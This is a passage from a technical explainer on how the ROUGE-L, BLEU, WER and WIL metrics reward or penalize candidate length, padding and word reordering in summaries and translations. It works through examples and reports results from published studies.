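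Scores on real data also tend to be higher for longer summaries, as Schluter (2017) found in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*. Schluter's program used the reference summaries to pick article sentences that would score well on ROUGE-1. These extracts scored 50.5 on the short DUC 2004 summaries, 64.1 on 335-word Wikipedia introductions and 83.6 on 805-word summaries of court judgments. These are different kinds of writing, so length can't account for the whole difference. But a score of 50 means something different for each collection, since it nearly matches the extracts' score on DUC 2004 and is far below their score on the court judgments.

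When only the candidate gets longer, chance matches grow more slowly than its length. Each of the *m* × *n* pairs of a reference word and a candidate word matches with probability 1/*V*, so there are *mn*/*V* matching pairs on average. These pairs are in random order. Among *N* randomly ordered items, the longest subsequence in the right order has about 2√*N* items when *N* is large, so the longest chain of matches has about 2√(*mn*/*V*) words. Kiwi and colleagues proved this for vocabularies that are large compared with the texts, provided *mn* is also many times *V*. A 50-word summary doesn't meet those conditions, so the formula is useful for the general pattern but not for predicting a score.

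Under this square-root pattern, doubling a candidate's length increases chance matches by about 41%. With a 50-word reference, going from 25 to 50 words increases *m* + *n* by 33%, so F1 rises, while going from 50 to 100 increases it by 50%, so F1 falls. F1 is highest when the candidate is as long as the reference. More generally, if *L* is proportional to *n* to the power *a*, with *a* between 0 and 1, F1 peaks when *n*/*m* equals *a*/(1 − *a*). That ratio is 1 for a square root, 1.5 for *a* = 0.6 and 3 for *a* = 0.75. Irrelevant padding can therefore help a candidate that is too short, but F1 keeps rising past the reference's length only if matches grow faster than the square root of *n*.

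Accidental matches can be more common in real text than in random sequences, because grammar puts articles and prepositions in similar places in different sentences, and texts written for the same purpose share stock phrases. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) used ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with paragraph-length answers, to measure the combined effect.

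| Answer submitted | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random answer to a different question | 16.2 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Their own system's answer | 24.4 |

An answer on the wrong topic scored about three-quarters as high as a human answer on the right one. In direct comparisons, people preferred the human answers 68% of the time and the system's 14%, although ROUGE-L scored the system's higher. Each question has about 12 human answers and the software keeps the best match, so accidental matches score somewhat higher than they would with one reference. Even so, a ROUGE-L of 16 on this test is not evidence that an answer is relevant.

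Copying the question five times raises the ROUGE-L score because each copy adds words that the chain can match. If the question contains one "the", a single copy can match only one "the" in a reference, while five copies can match up to five. Krishna and colleagues chose this test because they had found that longer outputs get higher ROUGE-L scores.

### Reordered content

Extra text that repeats the reference's content in a different order adds less to whole-text ROUGE-L than to ROUGE-1. Suppose a reference has five ten-word sentences with no repeated words, and a candidate copies them word for word, but in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The table shows the scores as the candidate gets longer.

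| Sentences so far | *n* | Shared words | ROUGE-1 F1 | *L* | Whole-text ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 3, 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.57 | 10 | 0.29 |
| 3, 1, 5 | 30 | 30 | 0.75 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 3, 1, 5, 2 | 40 | 40 | 0.89 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 30 | 0.60 |

Every new sentence raises ROUGE-1, but sentences 1 and 2 lower whole-text ROUGE-L. Sentence 1, for example, comes before sentence 3 in the reference, so it adds ten words to *n* and nothing to *L*. The four-sentence version therefore scores higher than the three-sentence one on ROUGE-1 but lower on whole-text ROUGE-L. Summary-level ROUGE-L gives the same scores as ROUGE-1 here.

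As a candidate gets longer, the number of words it shares with the reference grows faster than the length of their longest common subsequence. If a long candidate contains *N* of the reference's sentences, all equally long and in random order, the subsequence covers only about 2√*N* of them. Quadrupling *N* therefore quadruples the number of shared words but only about doubles the length of the subsequence.

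Most summaries are much less scrambled than this. Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020) observed in *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* that human-written headlines largely keep the word order of the sentence they summarize. Reordering is more likely to matter in a summary of several separate facts, which a writer can arrange more freely.

### Long references and short references

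Adding text is most likely to raise F1 when the reference is long and the score is low, because the cutoff is then low and many reference words are still unmatched. In the example with two 50-word texts and an *L* of 15, 35 reference words are unmatched, and a new passage needs to match only a little more than one of them for every seven words it adds.

The ELI5 results are consistent with the formula. When Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers short, its ROUGE-L fell. The full answers averaged 187 words, compared with 59 for examples from a public demo of a competing type of model, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that this length partly explains their system's lead. They also trained the system on a dialogue task with single-sentence replies, where it scored below the competing models it had beaten on ELI5. The formula predicts a change in this direction, but the result doesn't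 isolate the effect of length because training on a different task changes other things too.

When a reference is only a few words long, a good candidate soon matches all of it. The longest common subsequence then can't grow, so every further word lowers F1. A candidate that contains a four-word reference in full has an F1 of 1 at four words, 0.57 at ten and 0.33 at twenty. This is a serious problem when scoring a correct full-sentence answer against a reference of one or two words.

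A short reference doesn't always favor a short candidate, because a short candidate may miss the words in the reference. Schumann and colleagues tested a simple summarizer that copies the first words of a news sentence, on a collection where the human headlines average about eight words. Its F1 was highest when it copied about 18 words. With an eight-word reference, going from 8 to 18 words lowers the maximum possible F1 from 1 to 0.62, but the longer version still scored 4.2 points higher on ROUGE-1. This is probably because the first eight words of a sentence often miss what the headline mentions, and the next ten supply the few matches needed to raise F1. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in longer news summaries.

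The eight-word version was the standard baseline on this collection, but researchers compared it with systems whose summaries averaged 9 to 15 words. Some of the systems' apparent advantage may therefore have come from writing longer summaries.

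## How BLEU and word error rate treat length

ROUGE-L's F1 can be at most 0.67 whether a candidate is half as long as its reference or twice as long. But BLEU penalizes the short candidate more than the long one, and word error rate (WER) does the opposite, so the same change in length can improve a summary's score on one metric and worsen it on another.

### Matching runs of words

BLEU calculates precision separately for runs of one, two, three and four neighboring words. As in the example of the seven "the"s, a repeated run counts only as many times as it appears in the reference, a limit that Papineni and colleagues called *clipping*.

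Take the council reference again, "the council voted to close the old bridge", and a candidate that leaves out only "old":

| Run length | Runs in the candidate | Matching runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 2 words | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 3 words | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 4 words | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

BLEU combines the four precisions with a geometric mean, multiplying them and taking the fourth root, which gives 0.84 here. The missing word doesn't affect single-word precision, but the reference doesn't contain the pair "the bridge", so no run that includes this pair matches.

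Clipping seems to matter little in practice. In *BLEU Deconstructed*, Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) tuned a German-to-English translation system with and without clipping, and people ranked the two versions' output almost equally. This is probably because a system can't gain much by repeating common words when longer runs of words also have to match.

### The brevity penalty

With precision alone, a candidate could get a perfect score by copying four consecutive words from the reference and stopping. BLEU therefore multiplies the geometric mean by a *brevity penalty*. If *c* is the candidate's length and *r* is the reference's, the penalty is:

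- 1 if *c* > *r*
- exp(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* ≤ *r*

Here exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, where *e* is about 2.718. For a single text, *c* and *r* are *n* and *m*. The candidate without "old" has seven words and the reference has eight, so the penalty is exp(1 − 8/7), or 0.87, and BLEU is 0.73. Its ROUGE-L score is 0.93.

BLEU's brevity penalty is mild for candidates slightly shorter than the reference and severe for much shorter ones. A candidate at 90% of the reference's length loses about 11% of its score, one at half the length loses 63%, and one at a quarter of the length loses 95%.

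BLEU has no separate penalty for long candidates, but their extra words lower precision. A candidate that contains the whole reference plus an equal amount of other text scores just under 0.50. The maximum score for a candidate four times the reference's length is just under 0.25, which is five times the maximum for a candidate a quarter of the reference's length.

The brevity penalty depends only on the number of words, so adding nonsense reduces it as much as adding content does. Suppose a candidate copies the first 25 words of a 50-word reference. All its n-gram precisions are 1, so BLEU equals the brevity penalty, 0.37. Adding 25 words of nonsense at the end cuts each precision to about half but removes the penalty, and BLEU rises to 0.48. The same change lowers F1 from 0.67 to 0.50.

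If a short candidate has a BLEU score above zero, padding it raises the score until it is about as long as the reference. When the number of matches stays fixed, BLEU is roughly proportional to exp(1 − *r*/*c*)/*c*, where *c* is the candidate's length and *r* is the reference's. This expression peaks at *c* = *r*.

Once a summary is longer than the reference, BLEU depends only on precision, so added text must match at least as often as the existing text to avoid lowering the score. With F1, when the summary and reference are equally long, added text needs to match only about half as often as the existing text. BLEU therefore favors padding more than F1 does in short summaries and penalizes extra content more in long ones.

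### A substitute for recall

BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead of a recall term. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for several references per text, and a good translation can't contain every reference's choice of words. Lin and Och nevertheless argued for replacing the brevity penalty with ordinary recall.

Song and colleagues tested this idea on 10,278 pairs of translated sentences that people had ranked. They measured the metric's agreement with these rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

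| Share of runs used | With brevity penalty | Without brevity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (standard BLEU has the penalty) | 0.212 | 0.188 |
| Recall | 0.194 | 0.239 |

The penalty helps precision, which otherwise ignores missing content, but hurts recall, which already falls when content is missing. Single-word recall with no penalty, one of the simplest variants in the study, did best at 0.273.

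All of these values are low, and the advantage of recall disappeared when Song and colleagues ranked whole systems instead of sentences. The average rank correlation with human rankings of systems was 0.796 for standard BLEU and 0.793 for a recall version. The sentence-level result also doesn't carry over directly to summaries, because a summarizer has much more room than a translation system to raise recall by writing more.

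### One score for a whole test set

BLEU in its original form is calculated once for the entire test set, whereas ROUGE-L is an average of scores for individual texts. A program adds up the matching runs, the total runs and the lengths over all the texts, then applies the BLEU formula to these sums, so *c* and *r* are total lengths.

BLEU pools lengths across the corpus before computing the brevity penalty, so a summarizer whose lengths vary widely can avoid the penalty if its long candidates make up for its short ones. Suppose two references have 50 words each and the candidates have 25 and 75. Both totals are 100, so there is no penalty, although the 25-word candidate would lose 63% of its score if it were scored alone.

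The choice between pooling and averaging can reverse a ranking. In *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) compared methods for tuning an Arabic-to-English translation system, including PRO and MIRA. On the transcribed talks used for tuning, PRO scored higher than MIRA on average sentence BLEU (32.03 to 31.62) but lower on pooled BLEU (26.96 to 27.28).

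Text preparation also affects BLEU scores. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences of up to 1.8 points between commonly used configurations, mostly because programs split and normalized the reference text differently. Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that prepares the reference itself and doesn't accept one the user has already processed.

*TensorBLEU* (2025) calls SacreBLEU the standard for published results. But the software it introduces calculates BLEU sentence by sentence during training, so BLEU's peculiarities on single texts still matter.

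### Smoothing and short translations

BLEU is often zero on a single text. The earlier candidate "the council closed the bridge" shares four of its five words with the reference, but no run of three or four words, so its three-word and four-word precisions are zero. Because BLEU multiplies the precisions, the candidate scores zero, the same as a candidate with no matches.

*Smoothing* avoids this by adjusting the counts. A common version, BLEU+1, adds one to both the number of matches and the number of runs at each length. The council candidate's precisions become 5/6, 2/5, 1/4 and 1/3, with a geometric mean of 0.41. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 8/5), or 0.55, so the score is 0.22.

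Nakov and colleagues noticed that this upsets the balance between precision and length. An extra match implies an extra word in the reference, but the brevity penalty still uses the old reference length, *r*. Precision rises while the penalty stays the same, so shorter text scores relatively better. Adding one to *r* as well would lower the council candidate's penalty factor to 0.45 and its score to 0.18.

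The researchers investigated this because translation systems tuned with PRO produced translations that were too short. PRO takes pairs of possible translations of a sentence, compares their BLEU+1 scores, and adjusts the system to rank the higher-scoring one above the other. The table shows the length ratio after tuning, for news and similar text with four reference translations and for talks with one. For the last column, the researchers swapped the talks used for tuning and testing.

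| Score that PRO used | News and similar text | Talks | Talks, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| BLEU without smoothing | 0.987 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| BLEU+1 with one added to *r* | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| BLEU pooled over many sentences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Adding one to *r* brought the ratio closer to 1 in all three tests and raised BLEU on the test data by up to 0.65 points. Smoothing is only part of the explanation. If it were the main cause, removing it should have worked about as well, but removing smoothing hardly changed the ratio on the swapped talks. Some of the benefit of a longer *r* may come from a harsher penalty on short text.

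Scoring each sentence separately is another cause of short translations. A sentence longer than its reference loses precision and gains nothing, even when its extra words would offset a shortage elsewhere in the test set. Each sentence therefore stays a little short, and the shortages add up. When Nakov and colleagues gave MIRA a sentence-level score, its length ratios also fell, from about 1 to between 0.974 and 0.986. They attribute the remaining gap between MIRA and PRO to the tuning method itself.

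They also tried letting the brevity penalty rise above 1 for long sentences, which turns it into a bonus. On the talks, the system's output was then 2% to 3% too long, and its test score fell.

These experiments show that a detail of the scoring formula can change how much a system writes. Length changed by a few percent, in a task where the source text limits it. The experiments measured improvement by BLEU, so they don't establish that readers would prefer the longer translations.

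It is not obvious how best to smooth the penalty. Song and colleagues added one to both *c* and *r*, which makes the penalty milder for a short candidate, the opposite of what Nakov and colleagues wanted. This raised agreement with people only from 0.2116 to 0.2128.

### Counting errors

WER counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. A program lines up the reference and the candidate in order and sorts their words into four groups:

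- *hits* (*H*): reference words paired with the same word in the candidate
- *substitutions* (*S*): reference words paired with a different word
- *deletions* (*D*): reference words with no partner
- *insertions* (*I*): candidate words with no partner

Every reference word is a hit, a substitution or a deletion, so *H* + *S* + *D* = *m*. Every candidate word is a hit, a substitution or an insertion, so *H* + *S* + *I* = *n*. The error rate is:

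WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*m*

The program uses the alignment with the fewest errors. It finds this with a table like the one for the longest common subsequence, except that each cell holds the smallest number of edits so far. If the row's word and the column's word match, the program copies the number from the cell diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise it adds 1 to the smallest of the numbers above, to the left and in that diagonal cell. The first row and column count up from zero, because building a text from nothing takes one insertion per word.

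For "the council closed the bridge", the alignment has four hits, one substitution ("closed" for "close") and three deletions ("voted", "to" and "old"). WER is 4/8, or 0.50.

### The link to ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L and WER are closely related. The words that editing leaves unchanged appear in both texts in the same order, so they form a common subsequence. If substitutions aren't allowed, keeping the longest common subsequence minimizes the number of edits. It requires deleting the other *m* − *L* words of the reference and inserting the other *n* − *L* words of the candidate, for a total of *m* + *n* − 2*L*.

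*Mutually Uncorrelated Codes for DNA Storage* (2018) gives a short proof that no shorter series of edits exists. According to *A Guide to Similarity Measures* (2024), the total is the same if substitutions are allowed but each counts as two edits.

Dividing by the combined length of the texts gives:

(*m* + *n* − 2*L*)/(*m* + *n*) = 1 − 2*L*/(*m* + *n*) = 1 − F1

So 1 − F1 is an error rate. Unlike 1 − F1, WER divides by *m* alone and counts a substitution as one edit instead of two.

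The denominator has a large effect on how a metric treats length. Suppose *k* new words lengthen the common subsequence by *d*. Without substitutions, the number of edits changes by *k* − 2*d*. Word error rate divides this number by the fixed reference length *m*, so it falls only if more than half of the new words extend the match. F1 rises if the share of new words that extend the match is more than half the current score, which is 15% for a candidate at 0.30.

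Substitutions complicate this, but the edit count still has limits. The hits in any alignment are in order, so there can't be more than *L* of them. At least *m* − *L* reference words and *n* − *L* candidate words are therefore not hits, and one edit can deal with at most one of each. The alignment that uses only insertions and deletions is still available too. The fewest edits must therefore satisfy:

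max(*m*, *n*) − *L* ≤ edits ≤ *m* + *n* − 2*L*

The number of edits also cannot exceed max(*m*, *n*), because a program can always pair the texts word by word and substitute everything that differs. WER and ROUGE-L can disagree even when the texts are the same length. Two 50-word texts with an *L* of 15 always have an F1 of 0.30, but their WER can be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.00. It is 0.70 if the matching words are in the same positions in both texts, and 1.00 if they are the last 15 words of the reference and the first 15 of the candidate, with no other matches.

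Some padding also leaves WER unchanged, because a substitution counts the same as a deletion. The candidate that copies the first half of a 50-word reference has 25 deletions and a WER of 0.50. Adding 25 words of nonsense turns the deletions into substitutions, and WER stays at 0.50. The same padding raised BLEU and lowered F1.

### Worse than a blank page

A blank candidate has *m* deletions against a reference of *m* words, so its WER is *m*/*m*, or 1. A candidate no longer than the reference needs at most *m* edits, so its WER can't exceed 1, but a longer candidate's can.

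A candidate needs at least *n* − *L* edits and an empty one needs *m*, so any candidate longer than *m* + *L* words has a worse WER than an empty one. With a 50-word reference and an *L* of 15, this applies to every candidate of more than 65 words. Even a candidate that contains the entire reference scores worse than an empty one if it has 101 words, because its WER is at least 1.02, although its F1 is 0.66.

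A competent summary can easily have a worse word error rate (WER) than an empty one, which scores 1. At a ROUGE-L of 28.5, the average for human news summaries in *References Matter*, a summary a third longer than its reference already has a WER above 1. This makes WER a poor guide to summary quality.

Morris (2003), in *An Information Theoretic Measure of Sequence Recognition Performance*, objected to WER's lack of an upper limit even in speech recognition. Morris also objected that WER gives insertions more weight than deletions when error rates are high. Suppose a recognizer gets six words of a ten-word recording right and misses four, for a WER of 0.40. Inserting a word raises WER to 5/10, or 0.50. Missing an eleventh spoken word instead would raise it only to 5/11, or 0.45, because that word also makes the reference longer.

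That imbalance arises between recordings of different lengths. With a fixed reference, losing a correct word and inserting a wrong one each raise the word error rate by 1/*m*. But a candidate summary can lose at most *m* words, while it can add any number.

### Word information lost

Morris's alternative was *word information preserved*:

*H*²/((*H* + *S* + *D*)(*H* + *S* + *I*)) = (*H*/*m*) × (*H*/*n*)

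*Word information preserved* (WIP) is recall times precision, counting hits in the WER alignment as matches. *Word information lost* (WIL) is 1 minus WIP, so lower is better. The council candidate has a WIP of 4/8 × 4/5 = 0.40 and a WIL of 0.60.

Morris derived the formula as an approximation of the share of information about the spoken words that is preserved in the transcript. In an experiment with spoken digits, switching from WER to this measure substantially changed how well the recognizer appeared to handle different kinds of background noise.

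Word information lost (WIL) never exceeds 1, so a long candidate can't score worse than an empty one. Like F1, it treats length ratios symmetrically, so the best possible WIL is 0.50 whether the candidate is half or twice the reference's length.

WIL still penalizes candidates longer than the reference slightly less than F1 does. If the number of hits equals *L*, a small addition improves WIL when its match rate is above half the current precision, *L*/(2*n*). To improve F1, the match rate must be above *L*/(*m* + *n*), which is a higher threshold when *n* is greater than *m*. In the earlier example with a 50-word reference, a 40-word candidate with 18 matches and an 80-word candidate with 26 tie at an F1 of 0.40. The longer one has the better WIL, 0.83 versus 0.84.

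Morris, Maier and Green (2004) also proposed *match error rate* in *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL*. It is the share of aligned positions that are errors, (*S* + *D* + *I*)/(*H* + *S* + *D* + *I*). It can't exceed 1 either, because insertions also count in the denominator.

### Transcripts and summaries

A transcript has essentially one right wording, so WER estimates the work of correcting it, and penalizing every extra word makes sense. Morris and colleagues considered WER the right measure for dictation but not for most other uses of speech recognition, where how much information is conveyed matters more. *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation* (McCowan, Moore and colleagues, 2005) likewise criticizes WER for treating evaluation as string editing.

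The argument is stronger for summaries, because WER counts different wording, a different order of facts and added details as errors even when they are not mistakes.

Talukder and Shahariar (2026), in *Bangla Key2Text*, ran into this on a related task, in which a model writes a short Bangla text from a list of keywords. They tested two language models, BanglaT5 and mT5, after training both on the task. At a low setting of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, the metrics disagreed about which was better (all scores in percent):

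| Model | ROUGE-L | WIL (lower is better) | WER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaT5 | **39.07** | **83.56** | 136.99 |
| mT5 | 24.35 | 91.21 | **110.20** |

Both models had a WER above 100%, which is what an empty summary would score. BanglaT5's was higher, at 137%, even though it had far more matching text than mT5. Length must be involved, because the number of edits can't exceed the length of the longer text. A WER of 137% is therefore possible only if BanglaT5's excess words averaged at least 37% of the reference length. At a higher temperature, BanglaT5's WER fell to 70.92%, and it beat mT5 on all three metrics.

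The same study tested eight general-purpose models without training them on the task, and six had a WER above 100%. Talukder and Shahariar describe these models' output as often short, but some of it must have been longer than the references for WER to exceed 100%. Bangla-llama-2 had the worst WER of the eight, 125.3%, but the second-best ROUGE-L, 6.52. Its output was probably poor anyway, because that ROUGE-L is so low, so this disagreement between the metrics matters less than the one over BanglaT5 and mT5.

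### Word order

The metrics differ on reordering as well as length. The earlier candidate, which had its reference's three ten-word sentences in reverse order, scored 0.33 on whole-text ROUGE-L and 1 on the summary-level version. Its BLEU score is still 0.89, because only the runs of words that cross a sentence boundary fail to match. Its WER is 0.67, because the middle sentence lines up with the reference and the other 20 words count as substitutions.

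Translation researchers had already encountered this problem with WER. Lin and Och mention a variant called position-independent word error rate, which ignores word order.

The table puts this example next to the best possible results for candidates of the wrong length. For WER and WIL, lower is better.

| Metric | Too short (half the reference's length) | Too long (twice the reference's length) | Reordered (three sentences reversed) |
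|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text ROUGE-L (F1) | At most 0.67 | At most 0.67 | 0.33; only one chain of in-order matches counts |
| BLEU | At most 0.37, because of the brevity penalty | Just under 0.50, through lower precision | 0.89; only runs across sentence boundaries fail |
| WER | At least 0.50 | At least 1.00, the same as a blank page | 0.67; moved words count as errors |
| WIL | At least 0.50 | At least 0.50 | 0.89; moved words lower both precision and recall |

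## Three summaries that three metrics rank in three orders

Even one sentence is enough for ROUGE-L, WER and BLEU to rank the same candidates in three different orders. Take the ten-word reference "the council approved the new bridge plan after long debate" and three candidates:

- A: "the council approved the new bridge"
- B: "the council on monday approved the new bridge plan after a long and heated debate"
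- C: "after long debate the council approved the new bridge plan"

A stops early, B adds five words to the full reference, and C moves the last three words to the front. The table shows every count, with the best score on each metric in bold.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (*n*) | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| Longest common subsequence (*L*) | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 6/6 | 10/15 | 7/10 |
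| ROUGE-L recall | 6/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 |
| **ROUGE-L F1** | 12/16 = 0.75 | **20/25 = 0.80** | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Deletions | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Insertions | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Substitutions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **WER** (lower is better) | **4/10 = 0.40** | 5/10 = 0.50 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Matching single words | 6/6 | 10/15 | 10/10 |
| Matching runs of two | 5/5 | 6/14 | 8/9 |
| Matching runs of three | 4/4 | 4/13 | 6/8 |
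| Matching runs of four | 3/3 | 3/12 | 4/7 |
| Geometric mean of the four | 1 | 0.385 | 0.786 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.513 | 1 | 1 |
| **BLEU**, unsmoothed | 0.513 | 0.385 | **0.786** |

From best to worst, the summaries rank B, A, C on ROUGE-L; A, B, C on WER; and C, A, B on BLEU. The BLEU order is the reverse of the ROUGE-L order.

### Why ROUGE-L and WER disagree about A and B

No alignment here uses a substitution, so ROUGE-L and WER use the same edit counts: 4 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C. WER divides each count by the reference's ten words, so B's five insertions give it a higher error than A's four deletions. ROUGE-L's error, 1 − F1, divides each count by the combined length of the summary and the reference, which gives 4/16 for A, 5/25 for B and 6/20 for C. B's error of 0.20 is lower than A's 0.25 because B's extra words also increase the denominator.

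*Many Flavors of Edit Distance* (Bhattacharya, Dey and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the number of edits by the length of the longer text. Using the same edits that WER counts, this gives 0.40 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.60 for C, which ranks the summaries in the same order as ROUGE-L.

A has perfect precision, and B has perfect recall because it contains all of the reference's words in order. Ranking the summaries by precision alone gives A, C, B, and by recall alone gives B, C, A, so the choice of β also affects the order.

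### Why C is first on BLEU and last on the others

C consists of two unbroken pieces of the reference, one of three words and one of seven, in the wrong order, so ROUGE-L counts only the longer piece. WER counts each of the three moved words twice, as an insertion at the front and a deletion at the end. BLEU fails to match only the runs that cross the join between "debate" and "the": one of two words, two of three and three of four.

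BLEU ignores where in the candidate a matching run of words appears. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn point out in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that one can cut a candidate wherever two neighboring words don't match the reference as a pair, then shuffle the pieces without lowering its score. Their formula gives 362,880 arrangements of B. One is "heated monday long and debate a approved the new bridge plan after on the council". Its BLEU is still 0.385, but its ROUGE-L falls from 0.80 to 0.48 and its WER rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

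C scores well on BLEU only because its pieces are long. Papineni and colleagues note that a translation with the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" scores much lower on longer word sequences if every reference has "economy of East Asia".

WER ranks C low because it has no edit for moving words. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) added one in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. Their translation edit rate counts moving an unbroken block of words as a single edit, whatever its length and however far it moves. C then needs one edit and scores 0.10, while A and B stay at 0.40 and 0.50, which is the same order as BLEU's. Snover and colleagues concede that counting every move as one edit is "somewhat arbitrary". Counting each move as five edits would put C back in a tie with B.

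A and B lose BLEU points for different reasons. All of A's runs match, and it loses points only to the brevity penalty. B is long enough to avoid the penalty, but its extra words break up the reference in three places. If B instead read "the council approved the new bridge plan after long debate at its monday evening meeting", it would still have five extra words and the same ROUGE-L and WER, but its BLEU would be 0.63, ahead of A's.

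### Adding and removing a few words

Adding "that ran past midnight" to the end of B lowers its F1 to 20/29, or 0.69, because none of the four words is in the reference and *L* stays at 10. B drops from first to last on ROUGE-L, though its first fifteen words are unchanged. Two such words would have lowered B's score to 0.74, enough to put it behind A.

The longer version of B also ranks last on WER, at 0.90, so ROUGE-L and WER now give the same order: A, C, B. They agree because B gained a detail that may be true and useful, so their agreement isn't evidence that the new order is right.

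Removing "on monday" from the original B has the opposite effect. F1 rises to 0.87, WER falls to 0.30 and BLEU rises to 0.59, so B scores better than A on all three metrics. But B is now worse for a reader who wants to know when the vote took place.

Which candidate is best depends on what the reader needs, and the scores don't measure that. A would do for a headline, and B for someone who wants to know the day and the mood of the meeting, provided those details are correct. If the vote was on a Tuesday, B contains an error, but its scores are the same. Lin lists conciseness and content among the qualities that people traditionally judge in a summary, and here A is more concise while B has more content. McCowan and colleagues make a similar point about speech recognition. A missing word may be as harmful as an extra one in dictation, but more harmful in a system for searching recordings.

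C is the clearest example of a faultless summary with a low score, since it gives the reader everything the reference does. Snover and colleagues also tested a version of their metric that counts only the edits a person makes to get the candidate fluent and matching the reference's meaning, and C would need none. On 100 sentences from each of two Arabic-to-English systems, this version cut the average edit rate from 49.6% to 33.5%, so about a third of the edits counted against the original references weren't needed to correct the translations.

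### When unequal lengths cause a conflict

F1 and WER must rank some kinds of candidates in the same order. If every candidate only leaves words out of the reference, as A does, the longer candidate has the higher F1 and the lower WER. If every candidate contains the whole reference in order plus other words, as B does, the shorter one is better on both.

BLEU agrees with the other two metrics when the matching text is unbroken. Among excerpts of at least four consecutive words from the reference, the longest scores highest on all three metrics. The three also agree on candidates that contain the whole reference as one block, where the shortest scores highest.

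ROUGE-L and WER can conflict when a candidate that only omits words competes with one that only adds them. Let the first have *a* words and the second have *b*. Their F1 scores are 2*a*/(*m* + *a*) and 2*m*/(*m* + *b*), and their edit counts are *m* − *a* and *b* − *m*. Rearranging gives two conditions:

- ROUGE-L ranks the longer candidate first if *ab* < *m*².
- WER ranks the longer candidate first if *a* + *b* < 2*m*.

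ROUGE-L ranks these candidates by the ratio between their length and the reference's, while WER ranks them by the difference in words. For A and B, *ab* is 90, which is below 100, so B wins on ROUGE-L, but *a* + *b* is 21, which is above 20, so A wins on WER. A candidate that only adds words beats a six-word candidate like A on ROUGE-L if it has at most 16 words, but on WER only if it has at most 13.

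This kind of conflict occurs only when the shorter candidate wins on WER. If the longer candidate wins on WER, it also wins on ROUGE-L, because the product of two numbers can't exceed the square of their average, so *ab* is below *m*² whenever *a* + *b* is below 2*m*. This rule doesn't always hold for candidates that both omit and add words, as most real summaries do.

### Equal lengths don't guarantee agreement

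At a fixed length, ROUGE-L precision, recall and F1 always rank the candidates for one reference identically, but BLEU and WER can still give other orders. Compare C with two more ten-word candidates:

- D: "the city council approved a new bridge plan after debate"
- E: "the council approved the new bridge on monday without dissent"

| Candidate | *L* | ROUGE-L F1 | WER (lower is better) | BLEU |
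|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7 | 0.70 | 0.60 | **0.786** |
| D | 8 | **0.80** | **0.30** | 0.336 |
| E | 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.517 |

ROUGE-L ranks the summaries D, C, E; WER ranks them D, E, C; and BLEU ranks them C, E, D. Length doesn't cause these disagreements. D reads like a light paraphrase of the reference, but its small changes leave only one matching run of four words, which lowers its BLEU score. E beats C on WER because E's last four words line up with the reference's last four, and each pair counts as one substitution.

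When candidates have equal length, WER and ROUGE-L can rank them differently only because WER allows substitutions. If each candidate's best WER alignment uses only insertions and deletions, the two metrics must give the same order. When the best alignment includes substitutions, it may not preserve the longest common subsequence.

Leusch, Ueffing and Ney (2006) give such a case in *CDER*, with the reference "we met at the airport at seven o'clock" and the candidate "we have met at seven o'clock on the airport". They count the final period as a word. The longest common subsequence has six words, and turning the candidate into the reference while keeping all six takes seven edits. Keeping only "we", "met", "at" and the period takes six edits, because five are substitutions. WER is therefore 6/9, or 0.67.

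Even the error count can depend on the software. According to its documentation, sclite, a speech-scoring program from NIST, gives insertions and deletions a weight of 3 and substitutions a weight of 4 when choosing an alignment. With those weights, the seven-edit alignment totals 21 and the six-edit one totals 23, so sclite would choose the seven-edit alignment and report seven errors, a WER of 0.78. The counts for A, B and C are the same under either set of weights.

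Several alignments can also tie for the fewest edits, as *A Text-To-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) notes. In Lin's ROUGE-W example, the candidates A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D tie on ROUGE-L against the reference A B C D E F G, but the first, whose matching words are consecutive, scores better on WER (0.43 against 0.86) and BLEU (0.41 against 0). The second can be aligned with anywhere from one to four matching words, always with six edits. The choice of alignment doesn't affect WER, but word information lost is 0.98 with one match and 0.67 with four. *asr_eval* (2026) describes a newer speech-scoring tool that uses the number of correct matches to choose between alignments with the same number of errors.

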